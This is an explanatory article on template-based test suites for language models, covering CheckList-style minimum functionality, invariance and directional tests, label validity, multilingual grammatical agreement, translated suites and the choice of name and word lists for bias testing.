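# Template-based test suites for language models: building them, checking their labels and judging their coverage

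## What a template test suite is

A template test suite is a collection of short test inputs for a language system, most of them made by filling gaps in hand-written sentences with words from fixed lists. The author decides the right output for each sentence pattern, a program fills the gaps in every combination, and the system under test must give that output for every finished sentence. Researchers and companies use such suites to test classifiers, which sort text into categories such as favourable and unfavourable, and more recently to test chatbots and agents built on large language models. The method takes little effort and gives close control over the input, but it assumes that the right output for a pattern is the same whichever words fill the gaps, and an author can break that assumption without noticing.

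The standard example comes from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that introduced a testing method and software tool named CheckList. To find out whether a sentiment classifier (a program that judges whether a text expresses a good or a bad opinion) copes with negation, they wrote "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Each pair of curly brackets marks a gap. The paper prints only the beginning of each list of words; with a few additions the lists might run:

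- NEGATION: didn't, don't, can't say I
- POS_VERB: love, like, enjoy, appreciate
- THING: food, flight, service, seat, crew

Three times four times five makes 60 sentences. A negated positive verb expresses a poor opinion, so all 60 have the same expected answer.

| NEGATION | POS_VERB | THING | Finished sentence | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| didn't | love | food | I didn't love the food. | negative |
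| didn't | appreciate | crew | I didn't appreciate the crew. | negative |
| don't | enjoy | flight | I don't enjoy the flight. | negative |
| can't say I | like | seat | I can't say I like the seat. | negative |
| can't say I | appreciate | service | I can't say I appreciate the service. | negative |

Adding a sixth word to the last list would produce twelve more cases with no further work. In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a much larger set of cases generated from this template through Google's commercial sentiment service, which got 76.4% of them wrong.

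A template is a text with one or more placeholders, together with a rule for the expected answer. A placeholder is a marked gap, a filler is a word or phrase that goes into it, and a filler list is the fixed set of fillers that the author allows there. Expansion produces test cases by inserting fillers, usually in every combination (the Cartesian product of the lists). A test case is one finished text with its expected answer, or a pair of texts where the task requires a pair. A template family is all the test cases from one template, such as the 60 sentences above.

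Expansion replaces strings without regard to grammar. This causes little trouble in English, where CheckList needs only a small device to choose between "a lawyer" and "an engineer", but much more in some other languages. Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, point out that French adjectives agree in gender ("Juliette est grande" but "Julien est grand"), so a template that joins any name to any adjective will produce ungrammatical sentences. Their version of the method covers 12 languages and lets one placeholder take its gender, number or case from another.

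### The assumption about labels

Let t be a template with k placeholders and filler lists L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ. A choice of fillers e = (e₁, e₂, …, eₖ) takes one item from each list, and E(t) is the set of all the choices that the author permits. Write t(e) for the finished text, y(t) for the label that the author has set for the template, and g(x) for the answer that is really correct for a text x. The suite is valid only if, for every template t in it,

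g(t(e)) = y(t) for every e in E(t).

The author fixes the right side once, normally with two or three typical sentences in mind, so it stays the same even when the left side changes from one case to the next.

One bad filler can make a worse classifier outscore a better one. Suppose "can't help but" replaced "can't say I" in the 60 cases. It fits the gap and looks like a negation, but "I can't help but love the food" is praise, so 20 of the 60 cases would carry the wrong label. A flawless classifier would fail those 20, a failure rate of 33%, while a crude one that answers "negative" whenever it meets "didn't", "don't" or "can't" would pass every test.

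Each such decision can determine a very large number of labels. *LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) is a suite for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One of its templates pairs the premise "{NAME1} and {NAME2} are {ADJ}" with the conclusion "{NAME1} is {ADJ}" and has the single label "entail". The suite generates 363,000 cases from 363 templates, so each decision about a template labels a thousand cases on average.

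Some suites have no labels and check only that the output stays the same, or moves in a known direction, when a filler changes. These suites still make an assumption about how the correct labels compare. A test that expects equal outputs for fillers e and e′ is fair only if both filled templates have the same correct label, that is, if g(t(e)) = g(t(e′)).

### Why people build such suites

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to measure its accuracy on labelled data held out from training. A single accuracy figure can hide a specific weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on sentences from film reviews. On held-out sentences that contained a negation, the models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time, but they failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of template sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". The change of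 subject from films to air travel may explain some of that gap. But commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose listed uses include social media posts, did worse on the same test, with failure rates between 98.4% and 100%.

Held-out data also tends to share the faults of the training data, since both come from the same source. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier for toxic (rude or disrespectful) comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, and early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the over-represented words to the training data. They measured the effect by AUC, the probability that a classifier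 scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On the ordinary held-out comments, AUC barely changed, from 0.960 before the correction to 0.959 after. On sentences made from templates, it rose from 0.952 to 0.960, a modest improvement that the held-out comments did not show.

The case for templates is stronger for groups that are rarely mentioned. The word "transgender" occurred in 0.02% of comments in that training data. At the same rate, the held-out set of 31,866 comments would contain about six comments with the word, far too few to estimate an error rate. A template puts every identity term in the same sentences, so a difference in the scores can only come from the term.

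Then there is the cost of labels. Human raters had to judge each of the 127,820 comments in the Wikipedia training set, whereas the 77,000 template cases took their labels from the templates. How much this abundance helps a tester is less clear than the raw numbers suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions, and split them into three equal groups:

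| Help given | Tests written | Cases per test | Notable bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| a list of capabilities to examine | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| the list, plus templates and suggested fillers | 13.5 | 198.0 | 6.2 |

Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about forty, but most of the increase in bugs found came from giving people a list of things to look for. With six people in each group, the further increase from 5.5 to 6.2 bugs with templates could be chance. However, Ribeiro and colleagues report that participants without templates often tested the right idea, such as negation, with too little variety to expose the fault.

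### Where the method came from

Hand-built test suites predate current language models by decades. In the 1990s they were used mainly to check parsers and grammar checkers, programs that followed explicit rules. In *TSNLP*, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues describe a project that ran with European Commission funding from December 1993 to March 1996 and produced about 5,000 test items each in English, French and German. More than half of the items were deliberately ungrammatical. The builders made these by changing one thing in a correct sentence, such as replacing the verb in "L'ingénieur vient" (the engineer is coming) with "viens", which is the form for the wrong person. They kept the vocabulary small and avoided ambiguous words unless they were testing ambiguity, in effect choosing fillers that would keep the label correct.

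A second European project of the time, FraCaS, came closer to templates in the present sense. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) organised part of a set of inference problems around patterns with letters for variables, such as "Q As are Bs and all Bs are Cs", from which "Q As are Cs" may or may not follow. Q stands for a quantifier such as "some", "every" or "no". They wrote out each problem by hand and answered each one separately. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies that some delegates finished the survey, but the answer given for whether "No delegate finished the report on time" implies that no delegate finished the report is "Don't know". The pattern is the same but the quantifier changes the answer, so a program that filled in the pattern and gave every case the same label would have got many cases wrong. MacCartney later converted the collection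 into a machine-readable file of 346 problems, *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, and found that 41 of the original answers were not a plain "yes", "no" or "don't know" but something else, such as "Not many".

Automatic expansion with inherited labels became common in work on bias. In their Wikipedia study, presented in 2018, Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless patterns such as "I am a [IDENTITY] person, ask me anything" and toxic ones such as "I hate all [IDENTITY]", and built a set with equal numbers of harmless and toxic examples. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has 8,640 sentences made from eleven templates. Seven templates combine 60 ways of naming a person (forty first names and twenty phrases such as "my daughter") with 20 emotion words, which gives 1,200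 sentences each. The other four have no emotion word and give 60 each. The sentences have no correct scores; Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested whether a system scored pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" alike. Most of the 219 systems they tested showed a small but consistent difference by race or gender.

CheckList turned these separate efforts into a general procedure. Ribeiro and colleagues adopted the software engineering practice of testing a program only by its inputs and outputs, proposed a list of capabilities that most language tasks need, and released a tool that fills in the templates. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) then applied the approach to hate speech detection. Its templates, such as "I hate [IDENTITY].", produce equal numbers of test cases for seven protected groups.

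In current work the template is often a whole document. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), a hiring audit, gives language models identical résumés under different names and asks, among other things, how qualified the candidate is. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models written cases of patients in pain and changed only the patient's identity, using four races and two sexes. In their larger study, of 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. Templates are also used to test software agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs. At IBM, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin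 (2026), in *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, fill the placeholders in their test cases, including those for expected values, with live company data when the test runs.

### Two separate questions

Anyone who builds such a suite or judges a result from one needs to check whether the labels are correct (label validity) and whether the cases resemble the inputs the model will receive in use (coverage). These need separate checks because a suite can pass one and fail the other. All 60 sentences about food and flights may be labelled correctly even though hardly any real passenger writes "I can't say I appreciate the crew". A suite made by swapping the names in genuine customer messages may look realistic but still contain swaps that change the correct answer.

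Labels and coverage also need different kinds of evidence. A competent reader can check a label by reading the case, but checking coverage requires comparing the suite with text from outside it. Lehmann and colleagues made the same distinction in the 1990s, when they contrasted test suites, which offer control, with collections of natural text, whose main advantage is that people really wrote them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), a follow-up paper by the team behind the Wikipedia templates, cautions that synthetic test sets may not give accurate results for real situations, and that a hand-picked list of identity terms is unlikely to capture the variety of ways in which people discuss identity. The team therefore had human raters mark which identities real comments mentioned, which brought back much of the labelling work that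 templates had spared them.

Longer filler lists do not by themselves correct a template's label or vary the sentence around its gaps. When a template goes from 60 cases to 6,000, any mistake in its label affects a hundred times as many cases.

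## Writing templates and fixing the expected answers

A wrong label is easiest to correct before the template is expanded, when it affects one sentence instead of a thousand. The usual procedure therefore leaves the placeholders until late. The author chooses a capability, states the correct behaviour in one sentence, writes several wordings, marks the placeholders and sets the expected answer.

### From a capability to a template

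*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete record for one sentiment template, which tests the capability of negation. The behaviour tested is that a person who denies having a good opinion expresses a bad one, even when neutral words separate the denial from the opinion. The template is "{neg}, given {neutral}, that {i} {pos_verb_present} {the} {air_noun}", and the expected answer is "negative".

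| Placeholder | Number of fillers | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| neg | 3 | I can't say |
| neutral | 2 | my history with airplanes |
| i | 2 | we |
| pos_verb_present | 8 | recommend |
| the | 3 | this |
| air_noun | 3 | seat |

The entries in the last column, read from top to bottom, form the sentence "I can't say, given my history with airplanes, that we recommend this seat." The lists produce 864 such sentences, all with the same construction. A model that fails them may have trouble with negation in general or only with the phrase that interrupts the sentence, and the author needs to test other wordings to find out which.

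Tarunesh and colleagues built their inference suite, LoNLI, by first listing the phenomena under each capability. Those under comparison included comparative adjectives, superlatives, and whether two things can be compared at all. They then wrote several templates for each phenomenon, varying the number or order of statements. When a phenomenon was hard to put into a template, they either dropped it or turned to an outside resource, so the suite leans towards reasoning that fits a fixed pattern. Its tests of cause and effect, for example, rely on pairs of verbs such as "taught" and "learnt".

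Writing the behaviour as a sentence also exposes disagreements about the label. One LoNLI template produces the text "Toothpaste and eyeliner lie on the table. Jane asked for eyeliner." The suite's expected answer is that this implies Jane did not ask for the toothpaste, but annotators split evenly between that answer and "neutral". In conversation, people usually take a request for one thing to mean that the speaker did not want the other, but the request logically implies nothing about the toothpaste. The author has to decide which kind of inference the template should test, and a model has no access to that decision unless its instructions include it.

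Writing templates is fairly quick. Xing and colleagues put the rate at five to seven an hour, and Tarunesh and colleagues wrote 363 in close to 40 hours, or about nine an hour.

### The matrix and the three types of test

CheckList arranges a suite as a matrix with capabilities in the rows and types of test in the columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities as a starting point: vocabulary, relations between words such as synonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities (people and places), fairness, the order of events in time, negation, coreference (working out whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The author goes through the cells and writes at least one test wherever the combination makes sense. Part of the matrix for Google's sentiment service looked like this, with failure rates in the cells:

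| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

The middle row shows why one type of test is not enough. The service made no mistakes on simple sentences containing names, but it changed its answer on about a fifth of real tweets when the testers replaced one place name with another.

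A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple cases, each with a stated set Y of acceptable answers. The model passes a case when its answer f(x) to the text x is in Y. Usually Y has one member, such as "negative" for "I despised that aircraft", but it can have more. For "The food is not poor", Ribeiro and colleagues accept "positive" or "neutral", since the speaker may mean faint praise or no praise at all.

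In an **invariance test** the author changes an input in a way that should not matter and compares the two outputs. One airline tweet asks JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba, and the changed version has Canada instead. Under CheckList's rule a model fails only if its prediction changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and |p(x′) − p(x)| > 0.1.

Here x′ is the changed text and p is the model's probability. Suppose that a classifier answers "positive" whenever its probability for "positive" exceeds 0.5:

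| Probability before | Probability after | Does the answer change? | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.48 | yes | 0.05 | pass |
| 0.58 | 0.41 | yes | 0.17 | fail |
| 0.97 | 0.62 | no | 0.35 | pass |

Under this rule, a model passes if a slight shift in probability changes its answer in a borderline case, but it also passes if its confidence falls sharply without changing the answer. When a chatbot returns only a word, there is no probability to compare. Every change of answer then counts as a failure, so the chatbot's failure rate is not directly comparable with CheckList's.

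In a **directional test**, the author makes a change that should push the output a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the sentiment more positive. The model fails if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 passes and a rise from 0.20 to 0.35 fails. An unchanged score also passes, because the test only checks for increases above the threshold. Other directional tests require a specific answer. If two questions both ask for the population of England and the author changes the country to Turkey in one, a detector of duplicate questions must answer "not duplicates".

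Invariance tests and most directional tests need no labels, so they can run on real, unannotated text. But they measure consistency, not correctness, so a classifier that answers "negative" to everything passes every invariance test. A suite therefore also needs some minimum functionality tests.

### What CheckList found in 2019

The negation failures described earlier come from a wider set of tests, which Ribeiro and colleagues ran on BERT, RoBERTa and the three commercial services. They tested the services in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. BERT and RoBERTa classified 92.7% and 94.8% of held-out film reviews correctly. The invariance and directional tests used unlabelled tweets to airlines. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

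| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative adjective | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Neutral sentence | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Opinion that changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
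| Place name changed (invariance) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Person's name changed (invariance) | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Negative phrase added (directional) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

Almost every system failed when the negation came at the end of the sentence, though RoBERTa's failure rate of 7.2% shows that the test was passable even then. The systems failed less often on names, but those failures are harder to excuse because a passenger's destination doesn't indicate whether they are satisfied.

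These figures describe systems that are now seven years old. They do not estimate how often those systems erred in general, because Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates. The average of a column would have no clear meaning.

### Expected answers that the model can give

In the row for neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", BERT and RoBERTa failed 94.6% and 81.8% of cases, though they made almost no mistakes on plainly favourable or unfavourable sentences. Both models were trained on data with only two labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Training on two labels does little to produce probabilities in that range. The high failure rates therefore reflect the missing label and are weak evidence of whether the models can interpret the word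 "Australian" correctly.

An author who meets this problem can leave out the neutral cases, accept a set of answers, as with "not poor", or change the type of test, which can reveal more. For the template "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}", where the first placeholder takes an identity term, BERT always answered "negative" when the term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" when it was "Asian" or "straight". A test that accepted only "neutral" would count all six as the same failure, while an invariance test, which compares the answers across fillers, would show the difference between groups.

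With a chatbot, the prompt sets the output options. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, told the models to choose "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral", and to answer factual questions only with "Yes" or "No". Free-text answers need a rule for deciding whether they match. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, used a small language model to score how similar two answers were. After inspecting sample pairs by hand, they set thresholds of 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 for dissimilarity. Any such threshold is part of the expected answer, because changing it can turn passes into failures.

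In arithmetic problems, a formula can replace the fixed label. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) attaches an equation to each template, along with limits on the numbers that may fill it. If a problem involves having *a* apples and giving away *b*, the answer would be *a* − *b* and the limit *b* ≤ *a*. The program then calculates the expected answer for each choice of fillers, so cases from the same template can have different answers.

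The formula does not help if the question has two readings. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, found a template about dice that asked how much more likely one event was than another. The probabilities were one half and one quarter, so both "twice as likely" and "25 percentage points" were defensible. They caught this by generating 20 cases from every template, giving them to a strong model (Claude Opus 4.8) and reading each template on which it made a mistake. They then added an instruction to answer in percentage points.

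### Invariance and directional tests on large language models

Software engineers call these methods metamorphic testing. Each test checks a rule of the form "if two inputs are related in this way, their outputs must be related in that way". Cho and colleagues collected 191 such rules from 44 papers and found that the most common one requires equivalent outputs. They implemented 36 and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, covering question answering, inference, sentiment and extracting relations from text. The average failure rate was 18%, but individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%. The hardest rule required the model to report the opposite relation when the tester swapped the two entities in a one-way relation, such as that between a parent and a child.

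Cho and colleagues then read 937 of the reported failures and judged only about 60% of them to be real faults. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later overview of the same experiments, puts the figure at around 62% and attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language. If the 60% figure held for all the reported failures, the true failure rate would be about 11% rather than 18%. A language model wrote many of the changed inputs, including the paraphrases, so some false alarms may come from unintended changes in meaning.

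Racharak and colleagues ran a much smaller trial on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. They changed most of the inputs by hand. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed between 84% and 88% of the sentiment tests, depending on the capability, and Gemini passed between 74% and 90%. Negation was the weakest capability on the yes-or-no questions. Without background information, GPT-4o passed 66% of the negation tests and Gemini passed 60%.

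The negation results are doubtful because Racharak and colleagues assume that adding negation should reverse the answer, and their examples don't reverse the meaning. One changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon", which means almost the same thing. Their sentiment example changes "tired" to "not energetic", which doesn't reverse the meaning either. A model that answered both versions correctly would break the rule. With 50 cases per test, each mislabelled case shifts the pass rate by two percentage points.

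### Grammatical agreement

In English, CheckList's placeholder {a: job} takes care of "a" and "an", and an author can avoid most other trouble by keeping singular and plural fillers apart. In many languages a filler changes the words around it, or has to change its own form to fit them:

- In Italian, the article depends on how a noun begins as well as on its gender. Three masculine nouns can take three different articles: "il treno", "l'hotel", "lo studente".
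- In Slovak, a counted noun has one form after "one", another after two, three or four, and another from five upwards.
- In Russian, the preposition decides the case of the noun that follows it.

A program that inserts dictionary forms will break all these rules. The resulting sentences are often intelligible, so the errors are easy to overlook. But a failure on an ungrammatical sentence is poor evidence about the capability under test, because the grammar may have caused it.

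Hlavnova and Ruder fix this within the template by listing each filler with its inflected forms, indexed by features such as gender and number. The French template "{first_name} est {adj.<first_name.GENDER>}" picks the adjective form that matches the name. Template writers can add features that the standard list lacks, as Hlavnova and Ruder did for the first sounds of Italian nouns. Their Russian subtraction template handles both agreement and arithmetic. In one example, three strawberries and five pineapples are on a table, Anna eats two strawberries, and the question is how many strawberries remain. The template makes the verb feminine for Anna, puts each fruit in the form its number requires, and subtracts two from three to give "одна", the feminine form of "one".

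Software can generate the inflected forms that templates need in 55 languages. Its accuracy is above 90% for many of them but only 23% for Arabic. Hlavnova and Ruder expect people to check the output, and for their own experiments they wrote out every form by hand.

The tests used 2,000 cases generated from each template in 12 languages and gave the models no worked examples. PaLM 2, Google's strongest model in the trial, averaged 98.1% correct in English and 92.8% over all languages. The older mT5-XXL averaged 59.6% and 41.8%. Some weaknesses were specific to a language: PaLM 2 got 69% on telling the time in Swahili, where hours are counted from sunrise and sunset, and 77.5% on Chinese measure words. On one type of Finnish comparison it scored 0%, against 100% on a simpler type. The model may have failed every case, but a single faulty rule for matching answers would produce the same score,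 so results like this are worth checking against the raw outputs.

Agreement also complicates the scoring of answers. About half of the errors PaLM's largest version made on Slovak negation were wrong endings or accents. Whether such an answer should fail depends on the behaviour the author wants to test. If the question is who is not an engineer, a misspelled but recognisable answer shows the model understood the negation.

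### Translating a suite

Writing templates from scratch in every language takes native speakers' time. K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tried to extract them automatically in *Multilingual CheckList*. Their program expands an English template into sentences, machine-translates them and puts placeholders where the translations differ by only a word or two. It then searches for a small set of templates that covers all the translated sentences. One English template often becomes several, because grammatical gender or tense splits the translations into groups. For sentiment, 32 English templates became 105 in Hindi.

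About a third of the Hindi templates needed substantial correction or removal. Some errors came from the translation: "the service is poor" became a sentence with "garib", which means poor in the sense of lacking money. K and colleagues compared four ways of making a Hindi sentiment suite, with two software developers for each of the three that involved people:

| Method | Minutes per template | Failure rate of the tested model |
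|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch in Hindi | 5.4 | 6.7% |
| Translated by hand | 2.1 | 16.5% |
| Extracted, then corrected | 1.8 | 19.7% |
| Extracted, not corrected | 0 | 19.3% |

K and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that uncorrected templates give a good estimate when nobody is available to check them. That holds for the average but not for every capability. In Gujarati, the failure rate on vocabulary was 39.1% before correction and 29.1% after it, so broken or mistranslated templates appear to account for a quarter of the apparent failures. In the first row, the same model, tested on the same five capabilities, failed three times as often on the corrected suite as on the one written from scratch. On inference, however, it failed more often on the templates written from scratch (60.3%) than on the corrected ones (45.1%). A failure rate depends heavily on who wrote the templates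 and how, so it means little without that information.

Translation can also erase the contrast a test depends on. For *EuroGEST* (2025), a study of gender stereotypes in European languages, machine translation turned both "he said" and "she said" into the Italian "disse", which does not show gender. A human translator restored the difference with "disse lui" and "disse lei". In Turkish, the templates with gendered nouns are grammatical only if the noun comes first, but the study kept the noun at the end to match the other 29 languages. *EuroGEST* warns that this may make the Turkish results less reliable.

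Another way around the problem is to start from sentences that are already grammatical. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) draws its sentences from a treebank, a collection of text annotated for grammar, and changes only the case of one noun. For example, the model must choose between three forms of "child" in "The child draws a picture": "bavshvi", "bavshvma" and "bavshvs". The grammar of the sentence determines the correct answer. However, the treebank limits the supply of examples. One of the three cases was rare in it, and a native speaker had to provide the missing forms.

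Recent mathematics suites use multilingual templates to test newer models. Xu and colleagues made templates from 248 school problems and translated them into eight other languages, and native speakers reviewed the translations. They used placeholders only for names and numbers to simplify translation, and asked annotators for local names, such as Zainabu for Carla in Swahili. They generated five versions of each problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the nine languages. For the last two columns, each problem also included an irrelevant sentence.

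| Model | Original problems | New numbers | New names, irrelevant sentence | New numbers, irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.2 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 75.9 | 79.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 65.9 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

Changing the names lowered scores little, even with an irrelevant sentence added, but changing the numbers lowered GPT-4.1's score by more than 13 points. The models may have seen the original problems in training, but the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, so the scores understate what these models could do. Scores fell most in languages with little text online. With new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, the median loss among five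 commercial models was 13.5 points in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 4.7 in Chinese.

Enevoldsen and colleagues adapted the problems further, writing 100 templates in each of 15 languages and changing currencies and units as well as names. They kept only the chain of calculations the same. An automated check fills each template with its default values and confirms that the result matches the original problem, which catches a misplaced placeholder before it affects every case made from the template. They tested only models whose weights are public. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

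## Choosing the words that fill the placeholders

Most placeholders are easy to fill. In a test of negation, for example, "food", "seat" and "crew" work equally well. Fillers that stand for groups of people need more care. If a model scores a sentence lower with "Lakisha" than with "Emily", the cause could be the race each name suggests, but it could also be the social class it suggests or how common it is.

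### Where filler lists come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers that measured bias in text. The words in these lists, called seed words, stand for a concept such as "female" or "unpleasant", much as the words in a filler list do. The table shows how many of the papers drew on each kind of source, and some used several.

| Source of the words | Papers |
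|---|---|
| The body of text under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on bias measurement | 7 |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 |
| Dictionaries and other lexical resources | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Government population data | 2 |

Official records are the usual source for names, and they include counts that show how common each name is. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) compiled 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames from the voter files of six Southern US states, where voters state their own race when they register. Self-reported race is better evidence than a researcher's guess, but these records cover only part of the United States. The hiring audit *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* took the 25 most popular male and female names from the US Census Bureau,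 assuming that popular names appear often enough in a model's training data for it to associate them with a gender. Using popular names makes the gender signal clearer but leaves out applicants with unusual names.

Knowledge bases supply other kinds of filler. WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, records synonyms and antonyms. An encyclopedia can provide names of real people. For one study of names, described below, researchers compiled a list of controversial personalities based on how often their Wikipedia pages were edited.

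Reusing a list from an earlier paper makes results easier to compare, but it also carries over any faults in the list. Antoniak and Mimno found that researchers often adopted lists because earlier work had used them, without checking them again. Antoniak and Mimno also could not find the full list behind one published result, and in several other cases they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment.

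Authors who write their own word lists can introduce the association they are testing for. One published list for "domestic work" contained "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether a model associates women with domestic work would find the association partly because those words already refer to women. Asking more people does not always help, since they can share a stereotype. In a study that used crowd workers to check its entries, the list for "ugliness" included "fat" and "wrinkled".

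### Suggestions from a masked language model

People run out of ideas quickly when they write fillers by hand. CheckList therefore offers suggestions from RoBERTa, a masked language model, meaning one that learned to predict hidden words from the words around them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example "I really {mask} the flight." The procedure has four steps:

1. The author writes a sentence with a mask where the filler should go.
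2. The model proposes words that fit, in this case "enjoyed", "liked", "loved", "regret" and others.
3. The author sorts the proposals into positive, negative and neutral lists and discards the rest.
4. The author saves the lists and reuses them in other templates.

The third step keeps the labels correct, because "enjoyed" and "regret" are both likely words in that gap but need opposite labels. Some templates don't need this step. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used the nouns proposed for "This is a good {mask}" without filtering them.

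CheckList can also combine the masked model with WordNet, which lists synonyms for every sense of a word. For "poor", these include words for having little money as well as words for low quality, and the model helps pick out those that fit a sentence about an airline's service. CheckList also provides ready-made lists for common categories, including male and female first names, surnames, cities, countries, nationalities and religions.

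A masked model suggests probable words, so its suggestions tend to be common words in their usual settings. A single mask can also only be filled by one word, so the test's author has to supply phrases such as "can't say I". RoBERTa, which suggested the words, was also among the models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested. Words to which it assigns high probability may be easier for it than for the other systems, which would inflate its results.

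### What a fixed list leaves out

A small share of first names can cover most of a population. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on names, cites a study of a century of first names in Israel's population registry. Names that occurred more than 100 times covered 91% of people but made up only 2.93% of the different names. A list of popular names could therefore represent most Israelis while leaving out nearly all the names that might appear in a model's input. The proportions vary between societies. The Chuukese people of Micronesia, for example, traditionally give each child a unique name.

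An inclusion rule can remove an entire group. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) accepted a name for a racial group only if more than half of the people with that name belonged to the group. No name met this condition for American Indians or Alaska Natives, so the study could not include them. Researchers also choose to leave some groups out. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) combine three racial groups (White, Black and Hispanic) with two genders, so their results do not cover Asian applicants. Some characteristics, such as disability and sexual orientation, can hardly be inferred from a name, so a suite has to state them explicitly.

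Gender-ambiguous names cause problems whether a list includes or excludes them. Suppose 60% of people named Miaoran are women. Labelling the name female is wrong for the other 40%, but dropping it changes who the list represents. Gautam and colleagues point out that many Chinese names lose their association with gender when written in the Roman alphabet, so excluding ambiguous names removes Chinese names much more often than English ones.

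A list is also specific to a place and time. Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Some people in China use English nouns such as Cloud as names, which a list built from American records would miss. Names' associations with gender also change over the decades. Ordinary words fall out of use too. One of the "female" lists that Antoniak and Mimno collected includes "countrywoman" and "sororal", which few people now write. A model may fail on such a word only because it was rare in the training data.

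### Names as stand-ins for race and gender

Gautam and colleagues insist on distinguishing what a name indicates about who someone is from what it leads a reader to assume about them. They reject any conclusion about real people's identities that rests on names alone, but they accept studies of what a model associates with a name. They consider it only marginally acceptable to study bias against groups using imaginary people, as template suites mostly do, because this reinforces the idea that names reveal identity. A suite's author therefore needs to know whether the model, or a reader, associates each name with the group it is meant to represent.

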